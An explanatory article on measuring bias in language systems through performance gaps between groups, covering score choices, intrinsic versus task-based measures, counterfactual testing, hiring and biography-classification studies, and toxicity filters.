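# Measuring bias by performance gaps in language tasks, and how unbalanced test sets distort the result

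## What it means to measure bias in a language task

Measuring bias in a language task means testing whether a computer system that handles text treats some groups of people worse than others. Organisations use such systems to sort job applications, flag abusive posts, translate documents and answer questions. One common test is to run a system on texts from or about two groups and compare how often it is right for each. The difference is called a performance gap.

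Suppose a system screens job applications, forwarding some CVs to a recruiter and rejecting the rest. It forwards nine in ten of the qualified men but only six in ten of the qualified women. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), a critique of how researchers evaluate gender bias, uses a case like this because the harm is clear when an employer overlooks qualified women.

The case and the direction of its bias are hypothetical. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave thirteen large language models (systems that generate text and can follow written instructions) pairs of applications that were identical except for a man's or a woman's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured the men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured the women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Bias in either direction can have legal consequences. According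 to the paper, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software nearly every Fortune 500 company uses, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Tasks, groups and gold labels

A downstream task is a job people use a language system for, such as sorting CVs. Extrinsic bias measurement means measuring bias by how a system's results in such a task differ between groups. The findings apply to the task tested and may not carry over to another. *VIBE* (2026), a test of twelve models that take spoken input, compared results across speakers' accents and genders. The average disparity score was about 2 when the models reviewed job candidates and about 14 when they gave advice.

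A group is either a set of people who share a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race or dialect, or the set of texts about or by those people. The difference between "about" and "by" hardly matters for a CV, which is usually written by the person it describes, but it matters a good deal in a filter for abusive posts, where a post about Black people and a post in African-American English raise different worries. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found "racial bias" used for both. Group boundaries are also open to dispute. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out that labelling people can legitimise these boundaries, but they keep the labels because nobody can detect a disparity without them.

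The gold label is the answer that the test set counts as correct, usually assigned by a person. For a CV it would be "qualified" or "not qualified", and recruiters' judgements may carry the bias being tested. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, object on this ground to earlier studies that scored models against human ratings or past hires. They instead created CVs whose relative strength was known. Starting from a real job advertisement, they had a language model write a CV with exactly the required qualifications, then produce a weaker version with one to three of these removed, or a stronger one with one to three of the advertisement's preferred qualifications added. The correct choice is the stronger CV of the two. These CVs are less realistic, and when the researchers repeated the test with real CVs from a Reddit forum, the share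 of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average.

### From counts to gaps

Suppose a tester runs 400 CVs with gold labels, 200 from men and 200 from women, through the sorting system. The counts below are invented.

| | Men, qualified | Men, not qualified | Women, qualified | Women, not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System forwards | 90 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| System rejects | 10 | 70 | 20 | 140 |

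Each group has its own two-by-two table of right and wrong decisions. A forwarded CV is a true positive (TP) if the candidate is qualified and a false positive (FP) if not. A rejected CV is a false negative (FN) if the candidate is qualified and a true negative (TN) if not. Five common scores follow from these counts. The gap in the last column is the women's score minus the men's.

| Score | Formula | Men | Women | Gap |
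|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.15 |

TPR is the share of qualified applicants the system forwards, and FPR is the share of unqualified applicants it forwards. Precision is the share of forwarded CVs that came from qualified applicants. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. If the system forwarded all 200 women, recall would be perfect and precision would be 0.25. Their ordinary average would be 0.63, but F1 would be 0.40.

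The scores differ for the same 400 decisions. By TPR the system fails women badly, since it misses 20 of the 50 who are qualified. Accuracy is slightly higher for women, because 150 of their 200 CVs come from unqualified applicants and the system is good at rejecting those. Such rejections make up 140 of its 170 correct decisions about women. Accuracy has this weakness wherever one class is rare. *Classification Evaluation* (O'Connor, 2024) gives students an example in which only 100 tweets in a million concern a certain company's pies. A program that labelled every tweet as being about something else would find none of them and still be right 99.99 percent of the time. Precision shows no gap between the groups. Three in four forwarded CVs come from qualified applicants in each group, so a recruiter who saw only those CVs would notice nothing wrong.

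Which gap matters depends on how much harm each error does and to whom. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that in a CV filter an FPR gap may be more acceptable than a TPR gap, because a TPR gap means that the filter rejects a larger share of one gender's valid candidates. In a filter for abusive posts, where "positive" means "abusive", the FPR gap is more worrying because a false positive removes an innocent person's post.

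The base rate is the share of a group's test examples that truly belong to a class. Here the base rate of "qualified" is 0.50 for the men (100 of 200) and 0.25 for the women (50 of 200). The base rate affects accuracy, precision and F1, but it has no direct effect on TPR, which is calculated only from the qualified applicants, or on FPR, which is calculated only from the unqualified ones.

A tester also has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. Gallegos and colleagues write the requirement of group fairness as

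|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where M is the chosen score, G and G′ are any two groups, and ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. The formula leaves both M and ε open. It also leaves room for a system to satisfy the requirement for women and for Black applicants, each taken as a whole, while it fails Black women. The difference could equally be a ratio. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, treat every measure of this family as a score plus a way of comparing scores, and they find both forms in the literature, with differences the more common. For error rates near zero the form makes a practical difference: FPRs of 0.01 and 0.02 are one percentage point apart, yet the second group suffers false alarms twice as often.

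### Measures with and without a right answer

All five scores need gold labels, which are expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Orgad and Belinkov classify bias measures by whether they need gold labels and by how close they are to a real task. Performance measures compare a system's results with gold labels, and the standard example is the TPR gap between female and male applicants.

Prediction measures register only whether a system's output changes with the group. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, the models answered "yes" or "no" to each application, and the test set did not record who deserved a "yes". For gender there were 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the man and rejected the woman in 1,750 of them and did the reverse in 827. The difference of 923 pairs, divided by 48,048, gives the gap of 1.92 points. Pairs with the same answer for both applicants contribute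 nothing. This makes the measure easy to compute and interpret, but it does not measure competence. A screener that decided by the length of the applicant's employment history would show no gap, even if that were a poor criterion for the job. Castleman and colleagues therefore measure whether a model picks the better candidate separately from whether it treats equally good candidates alike, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

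Intrinsic measures examine a model's internal representations rather than its performance on a task. Language models turn words into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, such as "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "teacher", and two sets of attribute words, such as "man" and "male" against "woman" and "female". It calculates an effect size for how differently the two target sets relate to the two attribute sets, and uses a permutation test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. It is unclear what a large effect size means for a job applicant, and the evidence linking it to results in downstream tasks is weak.

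Researchers define "intrinsic" bias differently. Suppose a language model gives "he is an engineer" a higher probability than "she is an engineer". Orgad and Belinkov classify this under prediction measures because it concerns the model's output. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, count such probability-based measures as intrinsic because they involve no downstream task. A reader who compares two papers on "intrinsic bias" therefore has to check what each one measured. The question hardly arises for many commercial models because, as Doan and colleagues note, their makers keep the internal representations closed and outsiders can test only the outputs.

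### Different texts or the same text

The TPR gap in the invented example comes from a group comparison, in which the women's and men's CVs are different texts by different people. This matches how hiring systems are used in practice, but the two sets of CVs may differ in more than gender. If the women in the test set come from different industries or have shorter careers than the men, those differences may explain part of the gap. Gao and colleagues criticise an earlier study of language models in hiring on these grounds, because its CVs, scraped from the web, differed in education, experience and skills.

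In a counterfactual comparison, the tester takes one text and changes only the group it indicates. For example, Czarnowska and colleagues use the template "I like {person}" to produce the counterfactual pair "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". A system that rates the feeling in a sentence should rate both the same. If the system always gives the same output for the same text, any difference in output between the two versions must come from the change. Czarnowska and colleagues collected 22 measures from the literature. Most of those for group comparison used the system's final decisions, while all of those for counterfactual comparison used the probabilities behind the decisions. Probabilities are more sensitive for comparing pairs because changing a name may shift a probability without changing the decision.

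The tester's choice of what to change determines what the pair can measure. Swapping a name tests the response to names, but not to differences in how women and men describe their own careers. Castleman and colleagues signalled race and gender in two ways, by name and by explicit markers such as an award from an association of women professionals. Models could decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, and should have done so every time. They generally declined less often when the signal was explicit. With explicit signals, models wrongly preferred White men in 14 percent of cases, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups.

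Testers can use either group or counterfactual comparison, with or without gold labels. For example, a tester can measure performance on counterfactual pairs by swapping the names on CVs that already have gold labels and comparing true positive rates across the two versions.

### Harms of allocation and of representation

A measure of bias needs an account of the harm it is meant to reflect, because a score is not itself a harm. Harms of allocation arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, unfairly between groups. Harms of representation arise when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than other groups, or fails to recognise that it exists.

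A TPR gap in CV sorting is a harm of allocation, but many other gaps are harder to classify. If a translation program makes more mistakes in sentences about women, nobody has lost a job, and the program has not necessarily insulted anyone. Blodgett and colleagues class differences in system performance as representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds a separate category, capability fairness, for performance that is equal across groups or differs for a justifiable reason, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses a third category, quality of service. A separate category seems better because it doesn't assume what effects a worse translation has. Researchers often don't examine those effects. Thirty of the 146 papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues gave harms of allocation as a motive, and only four proposed a technique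 that measured or reduced them.

Anyone who computes a gap therefore has to work out when it is evidence that the system is biased and when it comes from the make-up of the test set. The invented CVs show how easily the two can be confused. If the women's half of the test set had had equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, the system's TPR and FPR would have been the same, but its accuracy would have been 0.77 for women and 0.80 for men, and the accuracy gap would have changed sign.

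## Why a performance gap counts as evidence of bias

The argument for measuring bias in downstream tasks has four steps:

1. A performance gap in a real task shows which people a system harms, and how.
2. A distance between word vectors shows neither.
3. The distance could still serve as a warning if it predicted performance gaps, but it does not do so reliably.
4. Researchers should therefore measure bias in the task itself.

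In the CV filter, the TPR gap means that qualified women lose interviews. Orgad and Belinkov note that the consequences are unclear when the only finding is that vectors for men's names lie closer to words like "career" and those for women's names closer to words like "family". A CV filter built on these vectors might reject more women, or it might learn to ignore the association because it does not help identify qualified applicants.

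Orgad and Belinkov acknowledge that intrinsic measures can sometimes quantify representational harms, since a link between women and family is itself a stereotype. But a stereotype inside a model reaches people only through the model's output, so researchers still have to examine that output to find out whom it affects.

Vector distances could still be useful if they predict performance gaps. Doctors measure blood pressure, which most patients cannot feel, because it predicts strokes. Experiments would have to establish whether vector distances are predictive too.

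### Whether word vectors predict performance gaps

Much of the research on reducing bias took the prediction for granted. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers that proposed ways to reduce gender bias in language systems. About a third used no extrinsic measure at all, so their claims of success rested on intrinsic measures. Orgad and Belinkov write at one point that "most" studies relied on intrinsic measures alone, but their list of papers supports the figure of about a third. Only two papers used more than three extrinsic measures on any task. Researchers may favor intrinsic measures for convenience, since these work on almost any text, while few datasets have the gold labels that a performance measure needs.

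Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, put the assumption to the test. Their intrinsic measure was WEAT, the word association test. Its inventors designed it to show that word vectors reproduce associations that psychologists had found by timing how quickly people pair words. Other researchers later adopted it as a predictor of bias in systems. For each word w, WEAT calculates

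s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over male words such as "he" and "brother", and b runs over female words such as "she" and "sister". The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, its score is 0.2. WEAT compares the scores of a set of career words with those of a set of family words and divides the difference by the standard deviation to get the effect size. A positive effect size means that the career words lean more towards the male words than the family words do.

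The team trained vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, on Wikipedia or on tweets. They varied the amount of bias in the vectors in two ways. Before training, they reduced the bias by removing some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or increased it by removing some that contradict one. After training, they used the Attract-Repel algorithm to push the vectors for "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pull them together. They then built each set of vectors into a system for a downstream task and kept the vectors fixed while the rest of the system learned. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the WEAT score and the system's gap in precision or recall. They compared hundreds of trained models in all.

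One of the tasks was English coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, and a system that associates farmers with men may get this wrong. The team used WinoBias, a set of sentences written to test pronouns against occupational stereotypes. The other task was detecting hate speech in English tweets that target men or women and Spanish tweets that target women or migrants. The team labelled the targets of ten thousand English tweets by hand.

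WEAT needed rewriting for Spanish. In the existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. The rewritten version balances the lists and adds a test that compares names common among migrants and non-migrants with pleasant and unpleasant words.

No correlation held in all conditions. The table shows the pattern for each task. "Positive" means that more bias in the vectors went with a larger gap.

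| Task and group | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, only when the team altered the training text |

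English hate speech showed no overall correlation, but recall followed two opposite trends. The correlation was moderately positive when the team altered the finished vectors and moderately negative when they altered the training text. An engineer who lowered a WEAT score would therefore not know whether the recall gap would shrink or grow.

The positive result for coreference may arise because WEAT and WinoBias both use common words for careers, so moving "she" closer to such words directly helps a system link "she" to the farmer. The lack of a correlation for fastText may arise because it builds the vector for "childish", for example, partly from the vectors for "child" and "ish", so changing one word affects many others. The choice of algorithm mattered even before the team altered anything. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech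 against women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they include fewer data points. The migrant test also relied on names, which are rare in tweets because users refer to each other by account name. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the one positive correlation for migrants is probably noise.

Readers of the paper also need to watch one of its terms. The main text defines "predictive parity" as equal precision for two groups, and the results use precision. The appendix gives a formula under the same name:

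P(Ŷ = 1 | A = x, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = y, Y = 0)

Here Y is the gold label, Ŷ is the system's decision, and x and y are two groups. The formula requires equal false positive rates for the two groups. A system can satisfy one definition and fail the other. In the invented CV example, the filter satisfies the definition in the main text because its precision was 0.75 for both men and women, but it fails the one in the appendix because its false positive rate was 0.30 for men and 0.07 for women.

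### Measuring on the same data or on different data

A correlation can also be missing because the two measures use different texts. Orgad and Belinkov examined this with classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa. They trained some on the original biographies, some on sets with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and some on biographies without explicit gender words such as "she".

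The intrinsic measure was compression, which reflects how easily a second program can recover a person's gender from the classifier's internal representations. The extrinsic measure was a sufficiency gap. Sufficiency requires that, among people the classifier assigns to the same occupation, women and men have the same distribution of true occupations.

When Orgad and Belinkov measured both compression and the performance gap on the biographies, r² was 0.567, so differences in compression accounted for more than half of the variation in the gap across classifiers. When they measured compression on WinoBias sentences instead, and the gap still on the biographies, r² fell to 0.025. A researcher who had run only the second test would have concluded that the gender information inside a classifier was unrelated to its gap.

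The value of 0.567 is the highest of nine, one for each extrinsic measure. The other eight ranged from 0.046 to 0.449 on the biographies, so using the same data made a correlation possible but did not guarantee one. On WinoBias, all nine values were 0.030 or lower. Extrinsic measures also depend on the data, since balancing the test set alone changed the precision gap in the same paper.

This experiment weakens the third step of the argument, because it offers another explanation for some of the missing correlations in the study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. WEAT uses fixed word lists rather than text from the task, and the clearest positive correlation appeared where the lists and the task shared career words. But a mismatch between the lists and the task cannot fully explain the missing correlations, because fastText showed no correlation on that same task with the same lists.

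### Later evidence from large language models

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought larger and more complicated models were unlikely to show a clearer link. This is hard to test because researchers disagree about what counts as intrinsic. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) describe how some researchers now include any test run before fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), as well as word probabilities. They also point out that word probabilities are hardly internal, since anyone could estimate them by having the model complete a sentence many times and counting the results.

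Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, argue that the studies that found no correlation all used measures requiring access to a model's internals. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) instead prompted models to match words such as "home" and "career" to one of two names, such as Julia or Ben. It then compared how well these answers and the models' word vectors predicted decisions. According to Abramski and colleagues, prompted measures of this kind are the better predictors.

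The strongest correlations come from *Bias after Prompting* (2025), in which Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on the WinoBias sentences. For the intrinsic measure, they recorded which of two occupations the model gave the higher probability of being the person the pronoun refers to. For the extrinsic measure, they posed the same choice as a multiple-choice question, with or without a few worked examples. For both measures, they calculated how much more often the model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male than when it was female.

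For questions about gender, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 for every model. It was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The team also tested one model with up to 100 worked examples in the prompt, including some chosen to contradict stereotypes, and the gender correlation remained at 0.90 or above.

These figures are far higher than those for word vectors, but the comparison was also far easier because the model, sentences and scoring were the same on both sides and only the form of the question changed. The "intrinsic" score is what Orgad and Belinkov would call a prediction measure. The study therefore shows that a model's preferences persist when the question format changes, but it provides no evidence about the distances that WEAT measures. As Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge, it also does not establish that one bias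 causes the other.

The bias can also change in size even when the correlation is high. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers put the choice as a question. The correlation was still 0.94 because the occupations that leaned male or female before the change mostly leaned the same way afterwards. Someone who measured only the intrinsic bias would have known its direction for most occupations but overestimated its size by about a factor of two.

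A line in the prompt could reverse the pattern. Telling the smaller Llama 3 8B that everyone in some stereotypically female occupations was a man, and that everyone in some stereotypically male ones was a woman, changed the correlation to −0.62. The same approach failed with Falcon 40B, where the correlation stayed at 0.87. Companies often add their own instructions to a model, so testing it without them can miss what users will encounter.

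*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared a model's preferred answers before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Biases that persisted when the question was reworded were more likely to match the original model's preference, while those that disappeared more often came from the later training. Some biases therefore carry over from the original model, but a tester who asks each question in only one way cannot tell which.

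A more direct test is to change the intrinsic bias and measure whether the performance gap changes too. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2025) did this with three small open models. It used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Further training made the stereotyped answer less probable and the other answer more probable, and penalised any difference between the two probabilities. The training also penalised changes in the model's responses to neutral prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06.

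The team then used the models to predict, from records turned into sentences, whether people had a job, earned more than $50,000 a year or were a good credit risk. They compared women and men on accuracy, the rate of positive decisions and error rates. When the models were fine-tuned as classifiers, the gap narrowed in 23 of 27 comparisons. Balancing the answers to questions about money therefore seems to have helped narrow the gap between women and men in these predictions.

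The effects were uneven and mostly small. On the employment data, the error-rate gap for Llama fell only from 0.275 to 0.265, although the intrinsic gap had fallen by nearly 90 percent. On the credit data, the error-rate gap nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.240. The statistical test counted how many comparisons improved, not by how much. It gave p = 0.019 for both positive decisions and error rates. For accuracy it gave p = 0.089, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, though one passage of the paper describes all three improvements as significant. Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that their experiments do not establish a direct or steadily increasing relationship between intrinsic bias and downstream gaps. The training also changed the whole model, so side effects may have contributed to the narrower gaps.

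Evidence against a close link comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight recent models in Spanish using Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background. In one part, the models saw only a surname and had to divide 100 points of probability between more and less prestigious universities or schools. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status outcomes 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more.

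In the other part, the models scored profiles that were identical except for the name, for university admission, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The difference in scores was close to zero for both of these models. Across all eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, with a p-value of 0.63.

With eight models, that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real correlation. The associations also had little to predict, because five models had effects so small that the study classed them as practically equivalent to zero. Scoring one profile at a time may have kept the effects small, since *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* had found GPT-4 less likely to make biased decisions when it did not have to compare two candidates. Even so, anyone who inferred discrimination from the 62-point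 association would have been wrong about the decisions in this test.

A similar lack of variation may explain a negative result for systems that combine images and text. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that bias did not carry over consistently from image models to the systems built on them. The proposed reason is that the language model stays fixed during training, so the image models all adapt to it and become alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994. If the finished systems are nearly the same, differences between the original image models cannot predict much about them.

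### How realistic the task has to be

The first step of the argument is about a gap in a real task, but many extrinsic tests use tasks that hardly anyone would give a system. Few people need a system to work out who "she" is in a sentence a researcher wrote about a nurse and a farmer. A gap on WinoBias is evidence that a system relies on stereotypes, but showing that someone is worse off as a result takes a further argument.

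Lum and colleagues checked whether artificial tests at least identify the model that is least biased in ordinary use. They ran three artificial tests of gender and occupation on seven models. One used WinoBias, and the others measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For comparison, they had the models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for English learners. They counted how often the person in these texts was male or female.

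Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. The study covers few models and only one kind of bias, but it does not support choosing a model by its score on an artificial test.

Model rankings also differed between realistic tasks. The least biased model for bedtime stories was often not the least biased for reading exercises, even though the type of bias and the scoring method were the same. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) found a similar inconsistency when it turned a well-known set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes into story prompts. A publisher choosing a model to write children's stories therefore has to test it on that task.

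## Measuring the gap in text classification

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as an occupation for a biography or "toxic" for an online comment. Each test text has a gold label that the classifier either matches or misses, so a performance gap is simpler to compute here than in most other tasks. The tester still has five decisions to make:

1. which error does harm, and to whom;
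2. how to sort the test texts into groups;
3. which score registers that error;
4. how to compare the groups' scores;
5. how to report the result for each group.

Testers first choose which type of error to measure, because that choice determines the score. Czarnowska and colleagues give two examples. A sentiment classifier that labels positive sentences about a group as negative can reinforce a stereotype, so the tester should count false negatives. When a system helps convict people of minor crimes, a false positive is worse than a false negative because a conviction can damage the rest of someone's life.

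The harm also depends on what people do with the output. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, imagine a classifier that gives a high toxicity score to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead read high-scoring comments first, they may publish those comments sooner and delay the rest. If they publish each batch of reviewed comments together, the bias may harm nobody.

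### Occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from their online biographies. Recruiters browse such biographies for candidates, so a surgeon whom the classifier doesn't recognise as one may never hear about a job. The harmful error is therefore a false negative, and the metric that captures it is the true positive rate (TPR).

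The team built its dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. This gave them 397,340 English biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. They took the correct label from each biography's opening sentence and showed the classifier only the rest. In an invented example, the sentence "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse" is removed, and the classifier has to infer "nurse" from a degree at Lehigh University and experience in patient support and diabetes.

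The team inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in their online biography. These biographies usually refer to their subject as "he" or "she", and the subject or someone who knows them usually writes the text, so the pronoun probably matches how the person identifies. The method can sort hundreds of thousands of texts without asking anyone their gender, but it covers only two genders, and the team could not check who had written each biography.

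For each occupation y, the gap is

Gap(women, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = woman, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | G = man, Y = y)

where Y is the gold occupation, Ŷ is the classifier's answer and G is the person's gender. A negative gap means that the classifier misses a larger share of the women in that occupation than of the men.

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 258,370 biographies and tested them on 99,335 others. The first used only which words occurred in the biography, the second averaged the vectors of those words, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. The first classifier correctly identified 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

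Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test set. Their share of the surgeons that the classifier correctly identified was smaller:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116

A recruiter relying on the classifier would therefore start with a pool of surgeons that had an even smaller share of women than the biographies did. The paper calls this compounding an imbalance. The team also simulated ten rounds in which the people correctly identified in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority's share kept shrinking. The simulation assumes that the link between a group's share and its gap stays the same, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not forecast any real labour market.

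As with surgeons, the gender in the minority in an occupation fared worse. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.85 for the word-list classifier, 0.86 for the averaged vectors and 0.82 for the neural network. Because these gaps would cancel out in an average over all the occupations, the paper plots each occupation separately.

One likely cause is that most surgeons in the training data are men, so the classifier treats "he" as evidence that someone is a surgeon. But the correlation alone can't establish this, because the women's and men's biographies are different texts. Female surgeons might, for example, work more often in specialities that are harder to tell apart from other medical jobs.

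### Without names and pronouns

To separate these explanations, the team deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy hardly changed. The correlations with the share of women fell, but only to 0.74 for the word-list classifier and the neural network and 0.71 for the averaged vectors.

The stripped biographies still contained clues to gender. The team trained other classifiers to guess a person's gender from these biographies, using a set with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations. The word-list version was right 65.5 percent of the time and the neural network 68.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" were among the strongest clues. When names and pronouns were removed, the network that predicted occupation gave more weight to "women" in every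 occupation.

The team also ran a counterfactual test in which they removed first names and swapped the other gendered words, for example changing "she" to "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5 percent of the biographies with the word-list classifier, 12.2 percent with averaged vectors and 4.6 percent with the neural network. Some of the errors fit stereotypes. The word-list classifier labelled some female rappers correctly only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7 percent of them as models.

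These percentages include changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so they are not performance gaps. Removing the names may also account for some of the changes. But the percentages do show that the classifiers responded to gender words when the rest of the biography stayed the same, which the TPR gap alone could not show.

### Newer models on the same biographies

The 2019 classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Current language models can attempt the task from instructions alone, and researchers still use these biographies to test them.

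*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) varied the first names in biographies given to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In line with stereotypes, the model recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. The correlation between how feminine a name is perceived to be and the TPR was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. The pattern found in 2019 therefore also appeared in a very different kind of model.

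*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested a Llama 3.1 model on a smaller version of the dataset. Its accuracy was 69.2 percent for men and 76.4 percent for women. The overall TPR gap was 6.05 points, but the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations was 28.50. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For example, gaps of +20 and −20 points in two occupations average 0, but their root mean square is 20. Some of the 28.50 may be due to chance if the smaller dataset has few women or men in some occupations.

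*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the same summary but an easier task, in which the model chooses between the right occupation and one fixed alternative. The measured gap depends on that alternative. Choosing between surgeon and physician would expose different mistakes from choosing between surgeon and rapper, and neither result would be comparable with the surgeon gap in the original 28-way task.

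The largest recent comparison comes from Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, who gave 30,000 of the biographies to sixteen open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 13.9 to 74.6 percent. Their gap measures how differently a model distributes women and men over the 28 occupations, whether or not it is right:

½ × Σ |share of women given occupation y − share of men given occupation y|

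where the sum runs over all the occupations. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap on this measure, because the women and men in the dataset really do have different occupations. The smallest gap, 13.3 points, belonged to a model that was right about only 28.7 percent of the biographies. The most accurate model had a gap of 23.5. Kher and colleagues weigh the gap against accuracy when they choose between models, but someone who went by the gap alone would pick one of the worst classifiers in the test.

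Gender gaps on this task have therefore persisted in classifiers newer than those of 2019. It is harder to judge whether the gaps have narrowed, because these studies changed the task, the measure or the set of biographies, and retesting on a balanced set can change some gaps again. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the strongest ones now available.

### Comments that mention a group

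False positives are the more worrying error in a filter for toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, also defined groups differently. They did not know who had written the comments in their data, so they grouped the comments by the identities mentioned in them.

Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" because they had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. The training data consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the word appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of comments overall.

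To measure the effect, the team inserted 51 identity terms into templates. Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences were toxic. Every term went into the same templates, so differences between terms could not come from the surrounding words or from different base rates. However, the sentences were less realistic, since few real comments are so simple.

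Dixon and colleagues summarised the results in a false positive equality difference:

Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, FPRₜ is the rate for sentences containing term t, and the sum runs over all the terms. A large value means that the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments much more often with some terms than with others. The sum doesn't show which terms those are, and the absolute value removes whether their rates are above or below the overall rate. The measure also leaves out abuse that the classifier misses, for which the team computed a matching sum of false negative rates.

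The team used the measure to test a remedy. They chose 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and added them to the training data so that the affected terms appeared in more non-toxic text. The false positive equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the choice of passages mattered more than the extra data.

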